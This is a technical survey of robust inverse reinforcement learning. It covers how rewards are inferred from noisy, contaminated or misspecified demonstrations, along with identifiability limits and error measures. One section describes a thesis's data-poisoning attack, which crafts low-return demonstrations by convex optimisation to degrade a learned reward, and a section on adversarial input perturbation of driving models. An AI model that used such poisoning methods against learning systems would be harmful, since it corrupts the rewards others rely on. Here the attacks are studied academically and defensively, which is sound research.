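# Robust inverse reinforcement learning from noisy or adversarially altered data

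## What is inferred from behaviour, how the data can be altered, and how error is measured

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with a record of how an agent, called the demonstrator, behaved, and looks for a reward function that accounts for that behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using IRL to acquire skills from examples and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Econometricians had already worked on much the same problem for years. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that their models of dynamic discrete choice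 and the entropy-based form of IRL are the same probabilistic model.

Records of behaviour are rarely clean. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) inferred the route preferences of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. Someone with a stake in the outcome can do more damage than a faulty GPS receiver, for instance by submitting false trips. Many methods aim to keep the inferred reward close to the true one under such conditions, but their guarantees differ. The most demanding guarantee bounds the worst-case error of the recovered reward. More often, the guarantee covers how well the reward predicts further behaviour, how well a policy trained on it performs, or how large the error is on average,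 all of which are easier to bound.

### Decisions in sequence

The usual model of the demonstrator's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. In the taxi study, the states were more than 300,000 road segments and the actions were 900,000 transitions at junctions.

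Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), as Abbeel and Ng did in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). A feature might be a mile of motorway or a hard left turn. The discounted sum of the features along a path ζ is a vector f(ζ), and the average of f(ζ) over the paths a policy π produces is the policy's feature expectation, μ(π). The value of the policy is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectation have the same value for any weights w.

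Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive a bound from this. If the weight vector w has length at most 1 and the learner's feature expectation lies within δ of the demonstrator's, the two policies differ in value by at most δ. The bound holds without knowledge of w. This is convenient for imitation, but it also means that the bound gives no information about w, so the learner can perform as well as the demonstrator while having inferred the wrong reward.

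### Demonstrations, purchases and comparisons

Ziebart and colleagues start from the fact that real demonstrators are not perfectly consistent, and so look for a probability distribution over paths instead of a single best path. Many distributions reproduce the demonstrator's average features. They choose the one with the greatest entropy, that is, the most spread-out one, because it adds no preference beyond what the features require. For an environment without randomness it has the form

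P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and probability grows exponentially with reward. Maximum-entropy IRL then picks the weights that maximise the log-likelihood of the m recorded paths,

L(w) = log P(ζ₁ | w) + … + log P(ζₘ | w).

The gradient of L, divided by m, is the demonstrator's average features minus the expected features under the model, so the fit is complete when the two are equal. If actions have random outcomes, the formula must also include the transition probabilities, and Ziebart and colleagues get a workable version only by assuming that this randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

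For example, a commuter can take a motorway (20 minutes) or a back road (22 minutes), and takes the motorway on 80 days out of 100. With travel time as the only feature, the likelihood is highest when exp(−2w) = 4, which gives w = −0.69 per minute. Each extra minute therefore halves a route's odds.

The inferred reward depends on the behavioural model, meaning the assumed link between reward and behaviour. A common alternative to maximum entropy over paths applies the exponential rule to each action in turn, weighting it by the best long-run value it leads to. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two on three equally good routes from A to B. Maximum entropy over paths gives each route a third of the probability. The action-by-action model gives one route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, because it divides probability among the actions at each junction rather than among whole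 routes. The same record of trips would therefore yield different rewards under the two models, even if the data were unaltered.

In economics the typical evidence is a purchase. A shopper faces prices p, has a budget b, and buys the bundle x with the highest utility u(x) among those with p·x ≤ b. Utility corresponds to reward in a one-step problem. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar, loaves cost 2, and a shopper with 12 dollars buys 6 apples and 3 loaves. Four apples and 4 loaves would also have cost 12 dollars, so u(6, 3) must be at least u(4, 4). One utility function that fits is the product of the two quantities, which is 18 for the chosen bundle and 16 for the alternative. Every purchase gives such an inequality against every other bundle the shopper could have afforded, and Afriat's theorem gives the conditions under which some sensible utility function is consistent with a finite list of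 purchases.

The remaining kind of evidence is a stated preference between two items, such as two routes or two drafts of a text. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

which depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). If 75 raters out of 100 prefer A, the maximum-likelihood estimate of that difference is log 3, about 1.10. For two paths and no others, the maximum-entropy formula reduces to exactly this expression, and the commuter's 80 days out of 100 amount to 80 votes for the motorway.

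### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

No amount of this evidence determines a unique reward. Adding 5 to every item's score does not change any Bradley–Terry probability. Replacing the shopper's utility with its logarithm, or any other increasing function of it, leads to the same purchases. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, as Ziebart and colleagues point out.

Sequential problems have a less obvious freedom. In the later, step-by-step version of maximum-entropy IRL, the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted future value, including a bonus for keeping choices random. Kang sets out the result, which goes back to work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by

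Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for some function Φ of the state, known as a potential. Such a change adds Φ(s) to the Q-value of every action in state s. The probabilities depend only on differences between actions in the same state, so Φ(s) cancels.

Consider an example with two states, home and work, where γ = 0.9 and the potential Φ is 10 at home and 0 at work. The potential adds 1 to the reward for staying at home and 10 for going to work, subtracts 9 for returning home, and adds nothing for staying at work. Someone who stays at home for two steps collects an extra 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Someone who goes to work and returns collects 10 − 0.9 × 9, which is also 1.9. The total bonus depends only on where a path begins and ends, so it does not affect the choice between paths that share both.

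Behaviour also does not determine the reward wherever the demonstrator never goes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this precise for general state spaces, where rewards are identifiable only up to potentials and up to changes on events that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy. A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals even less than a noisy one because it never takes inferior actions, while the noisy demonstrator's action frequencies carry information about how much worse those actions are. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimal behaviour does not in general determine how the reward ranks policies, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

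In an extreme example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the learner estimates the demonstrator's policy and sets r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which fits perfectly. This reward only restates the behaviour, but it gives the right difference in value between any two policies as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. It is therefore enough for comparing policies in the original environment, but not for learning what the demonstrator values or for use in another environment.

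The standard solution is to normalise the reward. Econometricians fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, often at zero, and Kang shows that the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor then determine the rest of the reward. But the anchor has to come from outside the data. In a classic application to bus maintenance, the anchor is the cost of a new engine.

### Altered data and changed environments

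A perturbation model defines which data can change, by how much, and whether the changes are random or chosen by an adversary. Four such models cover most of the literature.

Every observation may be shifted slightly. For example, GPS positions may be off by a few metres, prices may be rounded, and a camera may measure a joint's angle inaccurately. The model limits the size of each shift, or the average shift, but usually not the number of observations shifted.

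Alternatively, most observations are exact, but a fraction η, the contamination fraction, can be anything. If P is the true distribution, the learner receives data from (1 − η)P + ηQ, where Q is arbitrary. In a stronger version, an adversary inspects the finished data set and chooses which entries to overwrite, so it can remove the most informative demonstrations.

In comparison data, noise or an adversary flips some of the verdicts but leaves the items unchanged. In the earlier example, 75 of 100 raters preferred A. If each vote flips with probability 0.1, the expected share for A falls to 70 per cent and the estimated difference in reward falls from 1.10 to 0.85. An adversary who flips ten of the votes for A leaves 65 against 35 and an estimate of 0.62. If the flips are random and their rate is known, the learner can also correct for them, because the rate determines how far the expected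 share has shifted.

In the last model, the record may be perfect, but either the learner assumed the wrong transition probabilities or the reward will be used in a new environment. The potentials can now cause errors. Suppose roadworks send anyone who leaves home straight back there. The correct bonus for leaving would be 1, the same as for staying, but a reward learned before the roadworks still gives 10. This error was already in the learned reward but had no effect until the roadworks began. Skalse and Abate prove that for all the standard behavioural models, and for any difference between the old and new transition probabilities, however slight, some rewards explain the old behaviour equally well but have different optimal policies in the new environment. A change of discount factor has the same effect, except where actions have no influence on the next state.

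It is this last problem, and not altered data, that Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) address in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The vocabulary of the title is easy to misread. "Adversarial" refers to a training game between two models. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's transitions from those of the current policy, and the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier cannot tell apart from the demonstrator's. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition is the demonstrator's has the form

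D(s, a, s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The design uses g for the reward and h for the potential. "Robust" means that g should still lead to good behaviour after the dynamics change. Kang works out when the separation succeeds: the true reward and g must depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic and link the states closely enough, and the game must reach its exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the reward and the potential can again become mixed.

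Fu and colleagues took their demonstrations from a policy they had trained on the true reward, so they had no bad data to defend against. A forged demonstration would enter the classifier's training set labelled as the demonstrator's, with the same weight as a genuine one.

### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance suits models in which some observations are replaced, while Wasserstein distance suits models in which observations move. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It equals the smallest share of probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other, regardless of how far the mass moves. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that mass must move, across all ways of matching the two distributions.

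Take 100 readings on a line.

| Alteration | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| One reading moves by 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| All readings move by 0.1 in the same direction | 1 | 0.1 |

The second row assumes that no shifted reading equals another reading's original value. Total variation is small for the single outlier and reaches its maximum for the uniform shift, while the Wasserstein distance is larger for the outlier than for the shift.

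A guarantee stated in one distance can therefore give no useful bound under the other perturbation. Distributionally robust optimisation picks the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions near the data. This set often contains the distributions within a Wasserstein distance ε of the data. With ε = 0.1, it allows 1 per cent of the readings to move by 10 units on average, since 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, but it excludes the outlier at 1,000. Conversely, a contamination fraction of η = 0.01 does not limit the Wasserstein distance when readings can be arbitrarily large. If all readings must lie in an interval of width D, the Wasserstein distance is at most D times the total variation, so for η = 0.01 and D = 50 it cannot exceed 0.5. For verdicts on one pair of items, with "A" and "B" placed one unit apart, the two distances are equal.

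### What counts as error

Papers measure error in four main ways. The first is the distance between the true and recovered rewards. The second is the distance between the behaviours that the two rewards imply, for instance the total variation between their action probabilities. The third, prediction loss, measures how badly the recovered reward predicts the demonstrator's choices. The fourth, regret, is the true reward lost by following the policy derived from the recovered reward. The first two are both called reconstruction error, so a theorem about reconstruction error may refer to either one.

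The error measures can disagree sharply even for the commuter with two routes. Below, the reward is the motorway's advantage over the back road, in the units of the maximum-entropy model, and the prediction loss is the extra logarithmic loss per trip compared with the best possible forecast.

| Share of motorway trips: true, recovered | Reward distance | Total variation between behaviours | Extra prediction loss | Regret |
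|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99.9% | 2.31 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 51%, 49% | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.04, all that was at stake |

In the upper row, the recommendation is right even though the recovered reward is far off. In the lower row, the recommendation is wrong even though the reward is nearly exact and prediction is almost perfect, but the resulting loss is small. An average can be low even when a wrong recommendation causes a large loss. For example, a reward that predicts 999 out of 1,000 decisions correctly has an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If acting on it in the remaining case causes a regret of 5,000 units, the average regret is 5 units per decision.

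Prediction accuracy is a popular measure partly because it can be calculated without knowing the true reward. Ziebart and colleagues tested their taxi model on trips they had held back, and its most likely routes matched 78.8 per cent of the distance driven, against 72.4 per cent for a model that always picks the fastest route. They could not check the learned reward weights for turns and road types in the same way, because the drivers' true weights were unknown.

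Measuring error as reward distance also requires deciding which rewards count as the same, because behaviour determines the reward only up to potential shaping and similar transformations. One solution is to compare whole sets of rewards. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) characterises the set of all rewards that make the demonstrator's policy optimal. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures error as the Hausdorff distance between the true set and the estimated one, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee that some reward in the estimated set is close to the true one if the demonstrator's policy is estimated well, but behaviour alone does not reveal which reward that is.

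Skalse and Abate instead build a distance that ignores differences between rewards that don't change how policies are ranked. They object to Euclidean distance because multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far away without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite order. To compute a STARC distance, they first map rewards to the same representative if they differ only by a potential, or by how reward is distributed among possible next states with the expected value unchanged. They then rescale each representative to unit size and measure the distance between two of them. In their standard version, the result lies between 0 and 1. For the commuter, it is 0 in the upper row of the table and 1 in the lower.

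STARC distances are useful because a theorem uses them to bound worst-case regret from above and below. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the recovered reward. The true reward lost by the switch, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance, and for some such switch it is at least another constant times that distance. A bound on the worst-case STARC error therefore also bounds regret. Both constants and the distance itself are specific to one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. Skalse and Abate find that two rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well can be at distance 1, the maximum, when the distance is computed for an environment with different transition probabilities.

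## How far altered demonstrations can move the recovered reward

Maximum-entropy IRL sets the reward weights so that the model's expected features equal the average features in the data. Every demonstration counts equally in that average, whether genuine or forged. If someone replaces a share η of the demonstrations, the average changes and the weights change to match it, possibly by a large amount if the demonstrator is consistent.

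### The first-order shift

Let μ be the average feature vector of the genuine demonstrations and μ′ that of the replacements. The learner sees the average (1 − η)μ + ημ′, which is μ + η(μ′ − μ). Write m(w) for the features the model expects at weights w. The true weights satisfy m(w) = μ, while the estimate ŵ satisfies

m(ŵ) = μ + η(μ′ − μ).

In an exponential model like this one, the rate at which m changes with w is the covariance matrix Σ of the path features. It records how much each feature varies from path to path and how far the features vary together. For small η, m(ŵ) is therefore about m(w) + Σ(ŵ − w), and so

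ŵ − w ≈ η Σ⁻¹(μ′ − μ).

The shift grows with the share of forged data and with the gap between forged and genuine features. The inverse covariance makes the method fragile. A demonstrator who does nearly the same thing every time produces features that hardly vary, so Σ is small and its inverse is large. With several features, the method is most fragile in the directions where the features vary least. For example, a taxi driver's mileage varies a lot from trip to trip, but if the driver almost never makes an illegal U-turn, a few forged U-turns are enough to change the weight on U-turns drastically. If two features always rise and fall together, Σ has no inverse, and even clean data can't determine their separate weights.

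### A choice between two options

The smallest example has two options, A and B, and one feature, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The weight is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. A demonstrator who picks A 99 per cent of the time has a weight of log 99, or 4.60. If an adversary replaces 5 per cent of the recorded choices with B, the share of A falls to 0.95 × 0.99 = 94.05 per cent and the estimated weight falls to 2.76. The table repeats the calculation for other demonstrators with the same 5 per cent replacement. The last column shows the extra logarithmic loss per choice from using the estimate to predict genuine behaviour.

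| True share of A | True weight | Estimated weight | Fall in predicted share of A | Extra prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.77 | 0.045 | 0.009 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.76 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.92 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 2.94 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

If 5 per cent of the recorded choices are forged Bs, the estimated weight cannot exceed log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The true weight can be any size, so the weight error has no upper bound at fixed η. The predicted share of A falls by at most 5 percentage points, and the extra prediction loss is at most 0.052. A also remains the better option under the estimated weight, so there is no regret as long as the choice stays the same.

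The lost weight matters once another factor enters the decision. Suppose option A carries a toll, which the demonstrator values at −3.5 on the same scale. With the true weight of 4.60, A is still better by 1.10. With the estimate of 2.76, B looks better by 0.74, but choosing it would leave the demonstrator 1.10 worse off.

The first-order formula overstates the damage in this example. At 99 per cent the variance of the feature is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the formula gives a shift of −5, but the actual shift is −1.83 because the variance grows as the estimate moves towards an even split. The formula becomes exact if Σ is the average covariance along the line from w to ŵ, which is about 0.027 here. This correction hardly matters when the contamination fraction is tiny. With 0.1 per cent of the data replaced, the formula gives −0.100 and the exact shift is −0.095.

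Forged choices of A do much less harm. If they make up 5 per cent of the records, the estimate rises only from 4.60 to 4.65. But an adversary who can pick which records to overwrite could turn every genuine B into an A. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weight grows, so the estimate is infinite.

### Why a better estimator does not help

A different estimator cannot restore a bound on the weight, because different demonstrators can produce identical records. Suppose A makes up 95 per cent of the recorded choices and the learner knows that 5 per cent of the records are forged. The demonstrator may always choose A, with every B forged, or may choose A 94.7 per cent of the time, with only As forged. The true weight is infinite in the first case and log 18, or 2.89, in the second, but any method must give the same answer in both. More data would not help, since the frequencies would stay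 the same.

In this situation, a method can use the record to bound behaviour. The true share of A lies between 94.7 and 100 per cent, so the midpoint is off by at most 2.6 percentage points. To bound the weight too, the learner needs information that the record does not contain, such as an upper limit. If the weight cannot exceed 5, it lies between 2.89 and 5, and the midpoint is off by at most 1.1. A way to recognise forged records would also help, but a list of As and Bs offers none. Demonstrations of longer tasks contain more to check, so an adversary may have to make the forgeries resemble genuine ones.

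### The Waterloo attack

In a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah (2025) designed an attack under that restriction. The adversary knows the transition probabilities, the true reward and the expert's demonstrations, but can only contribute demonstrations. It looks for the policy with the lowest true return among those whose average feature counts stay within a set distance (the similarity bound) of the expert's.

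Alipanah searches over occupancy measures because searching over policies directly would be hard. An occupancy measure gives the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state at each step. The return and the feature counts are both linear in these numbers, and further linear constraints make arrivals in each state match departures from it. The problem is therefore convex, so standard software can find the worst permitted policy. Dividing each action's count by the total for its state gives the policy's action probabilities, which the adversary uses to generate demonstrations.

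It may not be obvious that the most damaging demonstrations are the ones with the lowest return. Alipanah proves it for a learner whose policy reproduces the average features of the mixed data. If the true reward is linear in those features, the learned policy has return

(1 − η) × (expert's return) + η × (adversary's return),

so the adversary can do no better than to minimise its own. The formula has another consequence. The adversary's return can fall short of the expert's by at most the similarity bound times the length of the true weight vector, and the learner loses only a fraction η of that shortfall. Policy performance therefore has a worst-case guarantee under this attack, although the recovered weights do not. The guarantee depends on the learner matching features. A learner that always takes the single best action under the inferred reward can change its behaviour abruptly after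 a small change in the weights.

In *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities*, Alipanah and Pant (2025) report that the average return fell by about 10 points, from about 16 with clean data, when 10 per cent of the demonstrations were malicious. Alipanah tested the attack in Cliff World, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The goal is worth 10 points, and the agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for each step into the cliff, over a horizon of 10 steps. Alipanah ran maximum-entropy IRL on data sets of 1,000 demonstrations each, trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored that policy on the true reward, averaging over 30 random seeds.

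A loss of that size requires a very loose similarity bound, though. In Alipanah's Cliff World plots, it appears at a bound of 10, the largest tested. At that setting, training on malicious demonstrations alone gives a return of roughly −80, which means about seven of the ten steps went into the cliff. Such demonstrations would be easy to tell from an expert's. The loss fits the formula, since a tenth of the gap between 16 and −80 is about 10. At a bound of 0.5, where the attack is harder to notice, malicious demonstrations alone give a return of about 8. By the same formula, making 10 per cent of the demonstrations malicious would then lower the return by less than 1 point.

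Alipanah found that the attack did more harm than demonstrations from a random policy under the same similarity bound. Ten per cent malicious data did about as much harm as 50 per cent random data in one comparison, and up to three times as much as 10 per cent random data in another. In Four Rooms, a larger maze with milder penalties and a horizon of 50 steps, performance declined more gradually, but malicious data was still more harmful than random data.

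The errors in the malicious Cliff World demonstrations clustered around the cliff, although the optimisation singled out the cliff only through the true reward. The covariance formula also places the weakness there, because an expert almost never goes there. Alipanah measured only the return of the resulting policy, so how far the reward weights moved is unknown.

Alipanah also tried to detect the attack with a neural network that compresses each demonstration into a short vector. In Four Rooms, forged and genuine demonstrations formed separate clusters, and forgeries made under looser similarity bounds lay further from the expert's demonstrations. In Cliff World, the two kinds overlapped considerably. *Adversarial Attacks in Imitation Learning (AIRL)* (Alipanah, 2025) describes a follow-up project that targets the adversarial IRL method of Fu and colleagues without access to the model's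 internal parameters.

Other attacks alter a trained model's inputs rather than the demonstrations. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, trained three kinds of model on real driving data, one of them in the style of adversarial IRL. They ran the models on live data in a test car, without letting them steer. On clean inputs, the models' errors were below 0.08 metres. When the researchers changed each number describing the scene by at most 0.05, the predicted end point of the car's path was off by up to about 8 metres. The IRL model was no more reliable than the others. Training on clean demonstrations doesn't protect a model from this kind of attack, but the attack doesn't change any reward the model has already learned.

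### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Even with perfect data and no adversary, the recovered reward can have large errors if the learner is slightly wrong about how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how far the recovered reward can then be from the true one. They measure this with the STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite order.

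Their first negative result concerns demonstrators who behave almost, but not exactly, as the model predicts. If the model is continuous (a small change in reward causes a small change in behaviour), no bound below 1 on the STARC distance holds for all rewards, however small the deviation in behaviour. The result covers maximum entropy and the other standard models of noisy choice. It holds because a nearly zero reward and its negative rank policies in opposite order, but both lead to nearly random behaviour, so a small deviation can make one look like the other.

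Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not help, because one can add the same large potential to the tiny reward and to its negative. Both rewards are then large, but the potential does not affect behaviour, and the difference between the two rewards is as small as before.

In the two-option table, the STARC distance is 0 in every row because the estimate always ranks A over B. Near an even split, it can jump to 1. If a demonstrator picks A 52 per cent of the time, replacing 5 per cent of the data with Bs lowers A's share to 49.4 per cent and reverses the ranking, although the weight moves by only about 0.10. This mistake matters little if the demonstrator was near an even split because they hardly care which option they get, but it may matter a lot if they care a great deal and choose carelessly. The demonstrations would look the same in both cases.

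The ambiguity that makes a recovered reward unreliable in a new environment also causes errors when the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities for the original one. Skalse and Abate prove that, wherever actions affect the next state, after even the slightest such mistake the STARC distance between the recovered and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which is about the distance between unrelated rewards.

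For the discount factor, they use an environment in which the agent can go straight to its destination or make a detour through an intermediate state. For example, one reward might make the detour better by 5, and a second might differ only by adding 900 to the first leg of the detour and subtracting 1,000 from the second leg. With a discount factor of 0.90, the changes cancel because 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so both rewards fit any record equally well for a learner who assumes 0.90. With a factor of 0.91, the second reward makes the detour worse by 5.

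A slippery floor can serve as an example for transition probabilities. A step to the right ends up straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. The first reward gives 1 for any of these outcomes. The second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse their signs for moves to the left, so they produce identical behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes in the intended direction, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

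Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that some errors are harmless. The temperature, which sets how noisy the demonstrator's choices are, can be wrong by any amount, because this only rescales the recovered reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. More generally, the paper shows that a standard noisy-choice model is robust to a wrong description of the demonstrator only if the demonstrator acts exactly as the model predicts for a slightly different reward.

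The theorems are worst-case statements, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove them. Reversing an advantage of 5 in the detour example took changes of 900 and 1,000, and a smaller error in the discount factor would have required larger changes. Restricting the learner to simple rewards, or to rewards that depend only on certain features, may exclude such pairs. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction, but note that the true reward must then satisfy it.

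Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, and they test their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, measure error by Euclidean distance, and for many of their results require the likelihood to be "strongly log-concave", a condition they leave mostly unexamined.

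For maximum-entropy IRL with linear rewards, the curvature of the log-likelihood is the feature covariance Σ, so strong log-concavity requires the demonstrator's features to vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction. If the variance in the two-option example never falls below v, replacing a share η of the data moves the weight by at most η/v. This bound does not cover the highly consistent demonstrators for whom the error was largest.

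Simulations suggest that a roughly correct model of the demonstrator is often good enough in practice. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares ways of inferring rewards from biased demonstrators in random decision problems and in a driving task. Treating a biased demonstrator as merely noisy made inference much worse. Assuming the right type of bias, such as short-sightedness, often worked much better than assuming noise, even when the learner misjudged how strong the bias was. The comparison uses average logarithmic loss, so it does not contradict the worst-case theorems.

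### Preferences and irrationality cannot be separated by behaviour alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer both a demonstrator's biases and their reward from the same data without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The argument assumes that the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, so it does not depend on the data being altered.

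Every reward is then compatible with every policy, because for any reward there is some planner that produces that policy. A commuter who always takes the motorway may want short journeys and plan well, or want long journeys and plan badly in a systematic way. Watching the commuter in other cities would not show which is true, because both explanations would fit there too. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity from potentials, which varied environments can help reduce.

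Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann note that whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward. This follows from comparing a reward R with its negative. A policy's regret under R is how far its return falls below the best return, and its regret under −R is how far its return under R rises above the worst. The two add up to the gap between best and worst, so at least one is half the gap or more.

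One might hope that the sensible explanation is also the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both planner and reward, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants nothing except to do exactly what they do.
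- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always picks the worst action.

Moreover, reversing both the planner and the reward in any reasonable pair gives a pair of almost the same length with the opposite preferences. These claims assume a programming language that can express operations such as "take the negative" briefly. It is a conjecture that a reasonable explanation is longer than the absurd ones, and the support offered for it is how much detail an account of human bias needs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine, and a full description of the planner would have to include such facts.

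The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply. Such an assumption can be quite weak. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that people take better paths more often than worse ones, which is enough to rule out the idea that a commuter who always avoids traffic jams wants to be in them. But it also infers the wrong reward whenever someone repeatedly makes the same mistake, because it treats the mistake as a preference.

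## Modelling demonstrator errors and discarding suspect demonstrations

Some methods account for flawed demonstrations by including the flaws in their model of the demonstrator's behaviour, while others give less weight to demonstrations that look wrong. Methods of the first kind usually recover a reward, but most of the second kind return only a policy, so their guarantees do not bound reward error.

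Random mistakes are fairly easy to handle, whether by modelling them or by discarding the demonstrations that contain them. It is harder to handle demonstrations that competently do the wrong thing. *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives examples. In one data set, 30 of 130 demonstrations carry an object towards the wrong release point. In another, 80 of 286 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block are mirror images of genuine ones, so the block heads for a mirrored goal. The mirrored movements are physically consistent, so checking each demonstration for impossible motion would not detect them. In that study the user specifies which demonstrations to delete, but the methods below have no such list.

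### Noisy rationality

The Boltzmann model applies the exponential rule to single actions and makes the noise level adjustable. The demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the long-run value of the action and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator's behaviour approaches optimal.

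*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this rule from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by a fixed margin on average. The most spread-out distribution with that average is the Boltzmann distribution, and the margin determines β. If two options are worth 10 and 0 and the margin is 1, the person picks the better one 90 per cent of the time, so β = 0.22.

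With a single demonstrator, changing β only rescales the recovered reward, so fitting β does not undo contamination. In the earlier two-option example, forged choices lowered the estimated weight from 4.60 to 2.76. A genuine demonstrator with the same reward but a 40 per cent lower β would have produced the same record.

The value of β matters more when a learner combines several kinds of feedback, some noisier than others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares a fitted β with a default value in simulations, measuring both regret and the mean squared error of the reward. The two measures mostly moved together. When the default was too low, however, it did about as well as the correct value on regret but had a higher reward error.

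*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator has no robustness to a wrong description of the demonstrator. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator still infers a reward with the right optimal policies for many kinds of wrong description, but systematic mistakes can mislead it. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to the reward at the bottom of a grid because the one at the top is too far away to be part of the plan. A Boltzmann learner infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

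Rare but extreme mistakes are also a problem. If an action is worse than the best one by a large amount G, its log-likelihood is about −βG. A few such actions can therefore outweigh many sensible ones, and the learner makes them more likely by shrinking the inferred gap.

### A reliability for every action

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, dealt with this problem by giving every recorded action its own reliability ρ between 0 and 1:

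P(a | s, ρ, R) = exp(ρQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(ρQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary model. At ρ = 0 all actions are equally likely whatever the reward, so the recorded action has no effect on the estimate. The learner does not observe ρ and has to infer it.

The prior on ρ encodes the assumption that errors are sparse, meaning that most actions are almost fully reliable and a few are worthless. Zheng and colleagues write ρ = exp(−u²) and give u a Laplace distribution. Its sharp peak at 0 keeps most reliabilities near 1, and its long tails allow a few near 0 without a large penalty.

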